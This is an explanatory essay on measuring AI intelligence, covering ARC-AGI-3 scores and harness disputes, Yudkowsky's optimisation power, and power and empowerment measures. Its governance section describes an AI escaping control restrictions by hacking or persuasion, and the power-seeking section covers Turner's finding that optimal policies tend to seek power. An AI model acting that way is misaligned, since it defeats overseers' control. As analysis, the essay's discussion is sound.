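ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the human figures came from more than 450 members of the public, who attended 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level.

When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least one person could solve each game. In its table for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played one of the games finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who played another did. OpenAI estimates from the logs that the average tester scored 48%.

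The human figure for a level is the median among people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't count. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but changed this because one lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody else could meet. *momom2's shortform* complains that the scoring guarantees high marks for humans, penalizes anything below human level and hides anything above it. This is fair about the cap and the 100% slogan. But even 48% was roughly a hundred times the best model's score at launch, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain the gap between humans and models.

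### From under 1% to 99.9%

The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok-4.20 scored 0.10%. In a 2025 preview contest with only three hidden games, a much smaller neural network had scored 12.58% by learning which actions changed the screen and trying as many of them as possible.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings to find out why. The models often identified what a key did but not what it was for, and they mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing things and matching shapes, but it kept clicking targets and never recovered. Its success on the first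 level was a coincidence, so a test of that level alone would have overstated its understanding of the game.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had set a record of 30.2% by 24 July. ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September, and Faisal gives the latest figures, from December. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while a provider's harness uses that company's own methods for managing a model's memory.

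| | Reported | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra, running in the provider's harness at maximum reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once one of the best models understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it succeeded. Astra tracked the games in its own compact shorthand, which included the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing and whether the player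 was carrying anything.

### The harness dispute

The gap between Astra's two scores results from an argument that began in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI staff, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, Sol could no longer see its oldest moves either.

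OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises old context instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model generated about a sixth as much text. OpenAI concluded that ARC Prize's measurements had reflected its choice of harness as well as the model.

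ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust harnesses. To demonstrate the problem, it released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, a working version of Block's lookup machine. In a less extreme case, Duke University researchers developed a harness using three of the games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game but left it at 0% on a game called BP35. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites this result as evidence that such harnesses don't transfer to unseen games. But neither game was among the three used to develop the harness, which suggests that it transferred to some unseen games and not others.

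The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in reply, still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that this makes comparisons between companies less equal, but thought that acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of harness separately.

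The Decoder's headline comparison isn't sound, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from ARC Prize's official test. There is also no simple way to convert one score into the other. The foundation's paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize now says the public games are harder than the semi-private set.

### The model, or the model with its memory and tools

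Chollet's distinction between ability and prior knowledge suggests a way to decide what belongs to the agent. A notebook would turn the forgetful agent into the one that keeps track, and raise its score from 4% to 100%, without containing anything about where the prize is. If the tester instead gave the agent a note with the prize's location, room 6, the score would also rise to 100%, but the tester would deserve the credit. OpenAI's two settings are like the notebook. They hold only the model's own earlier observations and reasoning, and nobody designed them for these games, so OpenAI seems to have had the stronger argument in July.

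ARC Prize can still defend its standard harness, which lets a model keep whatever notes it chooses to write. A model that fails to write down something important has made a mistake, and Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can do well with it. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. That may be true, but a low score with this harness could reflect poor note-taking by a model that would learn quickly if it could remember its own reasoning.

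In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues use a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The harness reached 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. This overstates first-attempt performance, because they reran games that scored below 80 with Fable 5 and kept the better score. The harness is harder to classify than some others because its method is human advice about how to investigate a game, but is general enough to apply to many other problems. The foundation expects the best ideas of this kind to end up inside the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

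The form of the input can also matter. People see these games as pictures. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game as a grid of numbers, and the model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. When given an image, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. Banwait ran this test only once. ARC Prize doubts that the format is what holds models back, because models with a suitable harness can solve games presented in the same way.

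An employer choosing an AI agent should test the model in the harness she will use. A researcher who wants to know what the model itself contributes should compare models in the same harness, and repeat the comparison in other harnesses, because some models depend on the harness more than others. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 points from its provider's harness, while Gemini 4 Argon gained 48.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

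A system that has already mastered every task in some range has nothing left to learn there. If intelligence is skill gained relative to prior knowledge, this system appears to have none, even though it can do all of those tasks.

Chollet's defenders could reply that intelligence is a disposition. A doctor who has learned nothing new this year may still be able to learn about a new disease next year. A tester could check whether a system has this ability by changing the rules of a task it has mastered, since a good learner would adapt but a system that only looks up stored answers would fail. This reply works for any real system, because none knows everything.

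Learning efficiency can't be measured in an imaginary system that has already mastered every possible task, including every altered version, because no tester could find anything for it to learn. People may disagree about whether to call such a system intelligent, as they do about Block's machine, but it would succeed at every task and could bring about any outcome within its physical reach. Learning efficiency is therefore the wrong measure for someone who only wants to know what a system can do now.

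Real models raise a milder version of the problem. They are trained on far more text than any person has read, and none of that training counts as an action. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI systems reason well only in fields that their training covered, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. A model trained on thousands of similar games would be closer to the agent that knows the room beforehand. Astra's results on hidden games make simple memorisation unlikely, but they can't rule out training on similar games. The human testers also had prior knowledge, and some had presumably played video games for years.

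ARC-AGI-3 also tests learning over a short period. An agent has to carry what it learns from one level to the next, but the benchmark doesn't check whether it can still play the game a month later. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that scored 75.56% using one graphics processor, without changing the model's weights during the games. Its files recorded confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. An agent like this could keep its files for later use, but whether it would use them well is closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues measured in their test of long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

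### What counting actions leaves out

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists several resources that an efficient learner might save, including data, time, computation and the risk of harm. The foundation chose to count only actions, so an agent is penalised for wasted moves but not for how long it thinks between them. Banwait points out that this choice favours systems that do a lot of calculation before they act. For example, an agent that has worked out the rules of a game could build a copy of it in code and try a million moves there without lowering its score.

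The computation for Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each they finished. If they finished 42% of games, as they did in the public set, each completed game cost about $35. Astra needed half as many actions as people but, by this rough estimate, cost ten times as much.

ARC Prize also compares Astra's cost with the cost of the electricity a human brain would use in a whole session, about 0.6 cents. That comparison is less useful because the price of running Astra covers much more than electricity.

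A model can cost less to run when it reasons more. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its maximum reasoning effort, but only 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning turned off. Presumably it made many more moves without reasoning, and each move cost money.

Whether actions are the right thing to count depends on the work. A chemist with one small sample can run only a few experiments, so an hour of thought before each one may be worthwhile. A driver in traffic has no time for that, even if it would save some turns of the wheel. A company with a million routine invoices will probably care more about the cost of processing each one than about the number of clicks.

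### What a perfect score does not show

ARC Prize published Astra's results in the same month that the heads of two companies announced the arrival of AGI. It called the results "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It had said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

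ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system that couldn't learn its games would fall short, but one that learned them all might still be unable to learn to run a business or raise a child. ARC Prize therefore treats the games as a test that a machine could pass without being generally intelligent, whereas Turing offered the imitation game as a test that an intelligent machine might fail. Faisal reports that the next version, planned for early 2027, will require systems to produce original ideas as well as discover rules that a designer has hidden.

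## Intelligence as steering toward preferred outcomes

Most of the measures so far score an agent against a goal someone else chose, such as a tester's request or a reward built into the environment. An agent with different aims scores low, however good it is at achieving them. AIXI's twin, which does everything it can to avoid reward, is the extreme case. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed measuring agents by their own preferences. An agent shows a lot of what he calls optimisation power if it achieves an outcome that it ranks highly and that would otherwise have been very unlikely.

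### Counting the bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky calculates an agent's optimisation power by ranking every possible outcome by the agent's preferences. He then finds the baseline probability, *P*, of an outcome that the agent likes at least as much as the one it got. The optimisation power is log₂(1/*P*) bits.

If eight outcomes are equally likely and the agent gets its second favourite, two of the eight are at least as good, so *P* is 1/4 and the agent has shown 2 bits. Yudkowsky notes in an earlier post, *Optimization*, that twenty bits corresponds to hitting a target of one in a million.

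The calculation includes every outcome at least as good as the actual one because almost any single outcome is improbable. The exact final position of a chess game is extremely unlikely whether the player wins or loses. But if she only cared about winning and she lost, every other position is at least as good as the one she got, so *P* is 1 and she scores zero bits.

### From optimisation to intelligence

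For Yudkowsky, intelligence requires more than bits of optimisation. Deep Blue could steer a chess game toward a win but do nothing else. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) contrasts bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, with a human engineer, who can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. So he requires the optimisation to work across many domains. He also requires efficiency, because natural selection works across many domains but is very slow and wasteful. He therefore defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

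This definition does not refer to people. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky imagines the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test based on the average pigeon, which makes much the same criticism as French's seagull example. He also wants the definition to credit shortcuts. Taking the opponent's queen off the board is cheating in chess, but the equivalent in real life may be a creative solution.

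Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate optimisation power exactly for a real problem, and he treats it as an ideal that practical measures can approximate. He also warns that the narrowness of a target doesn't correspond closely to most things we can observe in history.

A smaller target can be easier to hit than a larger one. A comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compares two tasks that each require producing ten million binary digits. In one, the digits must all be the same, and in the other, they must form an MP3 file of a nice song. Only two outputs have identical digits, so producing one takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. Producing a nice song takes fewer bits of optimisation, because there are many more nice songs, but it is much harder.

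Yudkowsky replied that identical digits seem easy only because people immediately think of a short program that prints them. An agent that guessed blindly, and learned only whether each guess was right, would find a song sooner than the digits. This is a fair defence of the number of bits as a measure of how small the target is, but it means bits are a poor guide to how much thought a task takes.

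### The choice of baseline

Suppose an agent in the eight rooms wants to reach whichever room the tester names and is indifferent between the other seven, so a miss scores 0 bits. If the baseline makes all eight rooms equally likely, reaching any named room scores 3 bits. If the baseline is the actual drift, which takes an inert object to room 5 only 1% of the time, reaching room 5 on request scores 6.64 bits, while reaching room 1 scores only 0.10.

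The table gives each contestant's average, treating the stone as if it wanted the requested room too.

| Average bits | Room 1, even baseline | Room 1, drift baseline | Room 5, even baseline | Room 5, drift baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never misses | 3.00 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 6.64 |
| Steering | 2.40 | 0.08 | 2.40 | 5.32 |
| Stone | 2.79 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

With the even baseline, the stone gets nearly full credit for ending up in room 1, where it was going anyway. With the drift baseline, anything that ends up in room 1 gets little credit, while the steering agent gets a lot for reaching room 5.

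Scoring in bits against the drift baseline also reverses the result of the lopsided benchmark, where the stone and the agent that always walks to room 1 both beat the steering agent. The steering agent averages 0.61 bits per trial, while the other two average 0.09 each. Subtracting a baseline success rate couldn't reverse the ranking. Bits can, because they give much more weight to the rare requests that the drift wouldn't satisfy, and this makes them more useful than success rates for finding out which contestant can steer.

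Both baselines are reasonable. The drift is what happens to something inert, and the even baseline is what happens to something that can walk but picks rooms at random. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't determine which to use. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that reviews proposals of this kind, calls the choice of baseline "the entire problem, basically". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so it is worth very different numbers of bits in the two places. The commenter also imagines two buttons side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first is worth vastly more bits.

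It can also be hard to say what the world would be like without an agent's efforts. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who drives you to the airport in an unfamiliar city. You can predict that you will reach the airport even though you can't predict the turns. A natural baseline is a car that turns at random at each junction. To construct it, you have to ignore everything you know about the friend's intentions but keep what you know about the car and the streets, so you must already have decided which part of the world is the agent.

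### Working out what an agent wants

The calculation also needs the agent's preferences, which a tester may have to infer from its behaviour. If someone flips a coin 30 times, a tester could claim that some hidden mind wanted whatever sequence came up, and credit that mind with 30 bits. The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that unless we limit what an agent might want, we can explain any behaviour as optimising something. He added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

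Yudkowsky's solution is to attribute preferences to a system only if this shortens the description of what it does. Suppose we know the tester's requests and want to record where the agent that never misses ends up. Listing the rooms takes 3 bits per trial. If the statement "it goes where the tester asks" takes 12 bits, it saves space from the fifth trial onward. Saying that a mind wanted one particular sequence of 30 coin flips takes as much space as listing the sequence, so it saves nothing. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads is no shorter than saying that it always does.

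A high number of bits isn't always evidence of an optimiser. In an example from a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, any optimiser in a certain situation would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits would then be evidence that no optimiser was at work, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. To judge whether an optimiser is present, we need to compare how likely the result is with one and without one.

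The test of description length also depends on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict people from the workings of their brains without needing to mention what they want. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that nothing would then be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. Another answered that bits measure how surprising a result would be if there were no optimiser, which we can calculate even when we know there is one. This seems right about the number of bits, but the choice of preferences still depends on the observer.

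An agent's mistakes can make its preferences look like the opposite of what they are. A reply to *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes Alice, who has spent her life in a room with one button. Everyone has given her convincing evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it often. Anyone who judged by results alone would conclude that she hates paintings. To infer her preferences correctly, we would have to know what she believes as well as what she does.

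Changing choices can also mislead an observer. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky says that a system isn't optimising if it goes round in circles, as when one gene variant displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first. But a commenter points out that a prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a book every few hours won't choose the same thing each time. Her preferences are consistent, but she wants water less after drinking.

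Even when we know exactly what an agent wants, its score in bits may not reflect what it could do. If the agent that always walks to room 1 does prefer that room, it gets its favourite outcome every time but scores only 0.10 bits against the drift, even though it could have reached any room. Optimisation power measures how far an agent has used its control to get something unlikely, so it can be low for an agent whose preferred outcome was likely anyway.

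### Using the strength of preferences

A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Coming second out of three seems like more of an achievement if the second prize is nearly as good as the first than if it is barely better than the third. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore looks for a measure based on utilities, numbers that represent how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. This is difficult because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Doubling them all, or adding 3 to each, doesn't change the preferences they represent, so it shouldn't change an agent's optimisation power.

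One candidate measures each utility relative to the worst outcome, then replaces *P* with the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This works badly in the eight-room example. If the requested room has a utility of 1 and the others 0, all the expected utility comes from the requested room, so reaching it scores 0 bits. But if we add to the list a ninth room that nobody can enter, with a utility of −1,000, reaching the requested room scores almost exactly 3 bits with the even baseline. The post says that an impossible outcome can change the score by lowering it, but a terrible one raises it toward Yudkowsky's figure.

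The post also considers a method by John Wentworth that converts utilities into description lengths. The difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their utilities, so doubling every utility also doubles the difference in bits.

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) explain why a good formula is hard to find. They wanted a measure that changes smoothly and stays the same when someone multiplies all the utilities by a positive number or adds a constant. It should be zero if an action leaves expected utility unchanged, and higher for actions with higher expected utility. The score for a gamble between two actions should be the average of their scores. They proved that any measure that meets all six conditions is just expected utility with some choice of zero and unit. The result was disappointing because they had hoped to find something as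 informative as Shannon's measure of information.

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the conditions. An agent that picks a room at random scores an average of 0.375 bits against the even baseline, although it has changed nothing. The measure can also rank the worse of two plans higher. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A safe plan that always yields 3 scores 0.58 bits. A gamble that yields 4 half the time and 0 otherwise scores 0.79 bits, though its expected utility is only 2.

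Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about gambles. He measures the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would do at least as well as the agent did, using a standard formula for how much two sets of probabilities differ. An agent that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. With the drift as the baseline, the stone scores zero for every request. The steering agent scores 2.2 bits when the tester asks for room 5 and −0.13 when she asks for room 1, which it reaches less often than the stone does. These scores are more sensible than Yudkowsky's, which are positive in every case. But an agent that never misses room 5 gets an infinite score, because the formula treats reducing the probability of a possible failure to zero as an infinitely large change.

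### Reaching a target despite disturbances

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. His definition uses neither preferences nor baselines.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Builders working on a house will likewise replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls aren't an optimising system, because moving one of them while the others are rolling changes where they all stop.

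The definition includes some very simple systems. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, so Flint counts it as a weak optimising system. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The stone in the eight rooms is like the ball if it drifts back to room 1 after someone moves it.

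Flint's account rightly excludes Filan's bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does nothing to bring back a drop that gets out. The set of target states is also no smaller than the set of starting states, since both consist of water inside the bottle. Yudkowsky could also exclude the cap by arguing that it is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as something with goals. That argument is less convincing for the liver, which is too complicated for a simple mechanical description.

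Flint avoids the absurd conclusion that a person's liver is trying to make money. He says that a person earning money and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, but that we shouldn't expect to find one part of it that does the optimising. He compares looking for such a part to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. But comparing the intelligence of two agents requires separating each agent from its surroundings, and Flint's definition gives no way to do this.

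It does include a property that helps distinguish the robot from the ball, which Flint calls retargetability. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it take the ball to the top of the valley instead, whereas changing where the ball rolls would require a lot of digging. In the eight rooms, the tester can redirect the steering agent with one word but would have to tilt the floor to redirect the stone. Retargetability is close to counterfactual control, and it doesn't depend on how improbable the target was.

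### The powerful fool and the brilliant prisoner

The most serious objection to Yudkowsky's definition is probably that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals, so it isn't clear how the definition distinguishes them from intelligence. Hanson raised this objection in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*.

Suppose a foolish king wants to be in room 5. He could never find it himself, so he tells his servants, and they carry him there. He scores 3 or 6.64 bits, the same as an agent that found its own way. A brilliant prisoner who also wants to be in room 5 scores zero because her jailer has locked her in room 2.

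The prisoner could also show her ability if the list of outcomes included what she writes in her cell. A correct proof of a difficult theorem would score an enormous number of bits, because random scribbling would almost never produce one. But if the jailer took away her pen, her score would return to zero even though she was just as intelligent as before.

Requiring success across many domains doesn't distinguish intelligence from resources, because money can buy houses, medicine, legal advice and chess lessons. A king may have a wider range of achievements than any scholar in his kingdom.

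The objection matters for some purposes but not others. Yudkowsky argues in *Optimization* that if an AI kills everyone, it makes no difference whether people would have called it "really intelligent". Someone assessing that danger should consider everything that helps the AI achieve its preferred outcomes, including its money and its access to computers. But someone choosing a new minister for the king needs to know how much of a candidate's record came from ability.

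### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky's reply was to divide optimisation power by the resources used, which is why his definition includes the word "efficient". The king used dozens of servants to get to room 5, so his score would fall. Some such correction is clearly necessary, because, as another comment on *Optimization* notes, the best method is usually to try every possibility if we ignore time and resources.

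Hanson objected that simple division makes little sense and suggested a production function, which economists use to relate a system's output to all its inputs. Yudkowsky admitted that dividing by total resources was "handwaving". If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratio is the same, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed.

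The difference between those two minds is enormous. If each operation could test one guess, blind guessing would take about a trillion operations to hit a 40-bit target, so the first mind may have no skill. An 80-bit target would take about a trillion trillion. Subtracting the bits that blind guessing would achieve with the same number of operations gives about 0 for the first mind and 39 for the second. Subtraction seems a better correction than division, at least when computation is the only resource.

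Most agents use many kinds of resource, and there is no obvious way to add servants, money and years of education together. Economists would use market prices, but Yudkowsky argues that prices depend on the judgement of the people who trade, so they can't measure how intelligent the whole economy is. He concludes that he might have to settle for a partial ranking, in which one agent is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources.

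Dividing by resources also fails at the other extreme. The stone gets 0.10 bits for reaching room 1 and uses no resources, so its efficiency is infinite. The prisoner still scores zero, however few resources she uses.

### Changing the policy and keeping the position

A more promising reply is to hold an agent's body and position fixed and measure how much better its choices are than others it could have made. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a version of this, which measures how unusual it would be for a randomly chosen plan to have an expected utility as high as that of the agent's plan.

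In the eight-room example, an agent's success can be measured against two baselines, a drifting stone and an agent that walks to a random room. The stone reaches room 5 one time in a hundred, so an agent that walks there scores 6.64 bits against the drift. A random walker reaches room 5 one time in eight. The ability to walk therefore accounts for 3.64 bits, and choosing the right room accounts for the other 3. For room 1, the choice of room is again worth 3 bits, but the ability to walk subtracts 2.9 because a random walker gets there much less often than a stone, which leaves 0.10 bits.

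The king's servants are like the legs. If he can give eight orders, and each sends him to a different room, choosing the right order counts as 3 bits however many servants he has, so his power no longer raises his score.

The prisoner still gets nothing, because every plan leaves her in room 2, however capable she is. To find out what she can do, we would have to let her out or put her on the throne and see whether she made better use of it than the king. Comparing agents in the same position, and repeating the comparison in many positions, seems to be the best way to separate intelligence from power. A single position might suit one agent's habits, which is also a good reason to keep "cross-domain" in Yudkowsky's definition.

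We still have to decide what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its position. A lawyer's knowledge of the law could count as part of her, or as something she owns, like her library. The baseline also depends on which plans we count as possible. If the king's options included every random noise he could make, rather than just eight orders, even saying "room 5" would be a remarkable achievement.

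### Wealth as earlier intelligence

Some defenders of the definition reply that wealth is a product of intelligence. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence. Someone who buys an iPhone doesn't have to design one, because clever engineers already have.

Another commenter, on *Optimization*, makes a similar observation as a criticism. He might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island he could manage at best a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this is partly why he speaks of "optimization processes" rather than optimisers. Building a nuclear power station takes an entire economy and a history of science as well as the engineers on the site.

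This is reasonable if we want to measure a whole civilisation. It doesn't help with the king, who inherited his throne and did none of the work that made it valuable. Some wealth, such as oil under a farmer's field, doesn't come from anyone's intelligence either.

The reply is stronger over long periods. A clever person who starts with nothing may become rich, and a fool may lose a fortune. The longer we observe them, the more their positions reflect their own decisions, although the prisoner might never get a chance to make any.

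### Separating intelligence, knowledge and control

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) defines intelligence, knowledge and control separately, so the fool and the prisoner can be scored on each. One agent is more intelligent than another in some field if more of its hypotheses turn out to be correct when both have the same knowledge and computing budget. Knowledge is the relevant information an agent can reach without doing experiments or gaining new permissions. Control is the set of actions an agent can carry out, which is closer to power in the everyday sense than to counterfactual control.

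Luuk scores each quality from 0 to 1 and combines them into an agent's competence, meaning its impact on the world:

competence = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*

Suppose the king scores 0.1 for intelligence, 0.2 for knowledge and 1 for control. His competence is 0.02 + 0.2 + 1, or 1.22. A prisoner who scores 1 for both intelligence and knowledge but only 0.05 for control has a competence of 0.15. The king has about eight times as much impact because he has far more control, even though he scores much lower on intelligence and knowledge.

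Luuk supports the formula with historical examples. Archimedes was brilliant, but he couldn't have discovered relativity because he lacked the mathematics and observations it depends on. But rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm after inheriting control of a state.

These examples show that intelligence isn't enough by itself, but they don't support the exact formula, which Luuk presents as a simplified scheme. With full knowledge and control, an agent with no intelligence already has a competence of 2, and perfect intelligence raises it only to 3. Under this formula, then, intelligence can never increase an agent's impact by more than half.

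Luuk also simulated agents searching for useful discoveries. More intelligent agents were more likely to choose the best available hypothesis, but each test took the same time for every agent. In a digital setting, an agent that deliberately chose the best hypothesis 90% of the time, and otherwise guessed, finished 8.6 times as fast as one that did so 10% of the time. When some steps needed approval, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. Physical experiments slowed even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis, which took 902 units of time when tests were slow and 9.4 when they were fast.

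Luuk concludes that people who want to make AI safer should restrict what it can do and know before trying to limit its intelligence. The simulations support this only for agents that can't get around the restrictions. Luuk agrees that a clever agent might gain control by hacking or persuasion, but argues that separate approvals and physical keys would make this much harder. If those barriers failed, the prisoner's intelligence would soon raise her score for control too.

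### The power of a position

We can also measure power as a property of a state, without measuring any agent. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues defined a quantity called POWER, which is roughly the reward that the best possible policy would collect from a given state onward, averaged over many different goals. Agents of different ability therefore have the same POWER when they are in the same state.

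Suppose the goal is equally likely to be any of the eight rooms, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. With the best policy, someone who starts in the corridor and can walk always reaches the goal, so her average reward is 1. With the best policy, a prisoner locked in room 2 succeeds only when room 2 is the goal, so her average reward is 1/8. Her position is therefore one eighth as powerful as the corridor, however clever she is.

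Dividing an agent's average reward by this maximum gives a rough measure of how well it uses its position. Starting from the corridor, the steering agent gets 80% of the maximum. In the locked room, every agent gets 100%, including the stone, so the ratio can't measure the prisoner's ability either.

Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, keeping options open tends to increase POWER and tends to be the best policy. If one door from the corridor leads only to room 1, another leads to a hall with the other seven rooms, and nobody can turn back, then the hall is the better choice for seven of the eight possible goals. The result applies to most goals, not all, so an agent that wants room 1 should still take the first door. It also describes the best policies, which a real agent may not follow.

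POWER depends on how likely each goal is, just as optimisation power depends on the baseline. If room 1 were the goal 90% of the time, being locked in room 1 would have a POWER of 0.9, nearly as high as being free to walk anywhere. Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions could affect its future, avoids this problem because it doesn't use goals.

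## Control as the range of futures an agent can bring about

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces a measure of how far an agent could affect its own future. Calculating it requires no goals, rewards or preferences. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open, and would rather be free than imprisoned, whatever they want at the moment. The paper uses examples like these to introduce the measure.

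Players of the board game Othello discovered a similar idea when they began to value mobility, the number of moves open to a player. But counting moves isn't enough in general, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) solves this by treating an agent's actions as messages sent into the future. The agent has control to the extent that someone could work out from what happened later what it had done.

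### Mutual information and channel capacity

If someone is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, an observer's uncertainty about where she is amounts to 3 bits. Suppose a friend says she is on the ground floor, which has two of the rooms. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the friend's message carried 2 bits. Mutual information is the average size of this reduction:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

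*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains once *X* is known. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if *X* is an action and *Y* is its outcome, the mutual information is high when outcomes vary a lot but each action has a predictable one. If a button starts a lottery machine, the outcomes vary, but pressing it harder or twice doesn't help predict the number, so the mutual information is low.

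Mutual information also depends on how the sender behaves. Someone who sends the same message every day conveys no information, however good the telephone line is. The capacity of a channel is the highest mutual information that any sender could achieve by choosing how often to send each message, so it depends only on the channel.

### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues define an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its next *n* actions to what its sensors register afterwards:

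empowerment = max *I*(actions; later sensor reading)

The formula takes the maximum over every possible way of choosing the actions. If each action has only one possible result, it reduces to the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. For example, an agent on a grid that can move in four directions or stay put has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. On open floor, these sequences lead to only 61 different squares, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.9 bits. At the end of a narrow corridor, the agent can reach six squares, which gives 2.6 bits.

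In the eight rooms, every walker reaches the room it heads for, so its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The stone and a prisoner locked in room 2 have zero empowerment. If the floor were slippery and walkers slid into one of the other seven rooms at random 20% of the time, their empowerment would fall to 1.72 bits. On the normal floor, the steering agent also misses its target 20% of the time, but because it heads for the wrong room, so its empowerment is still 3 bits.

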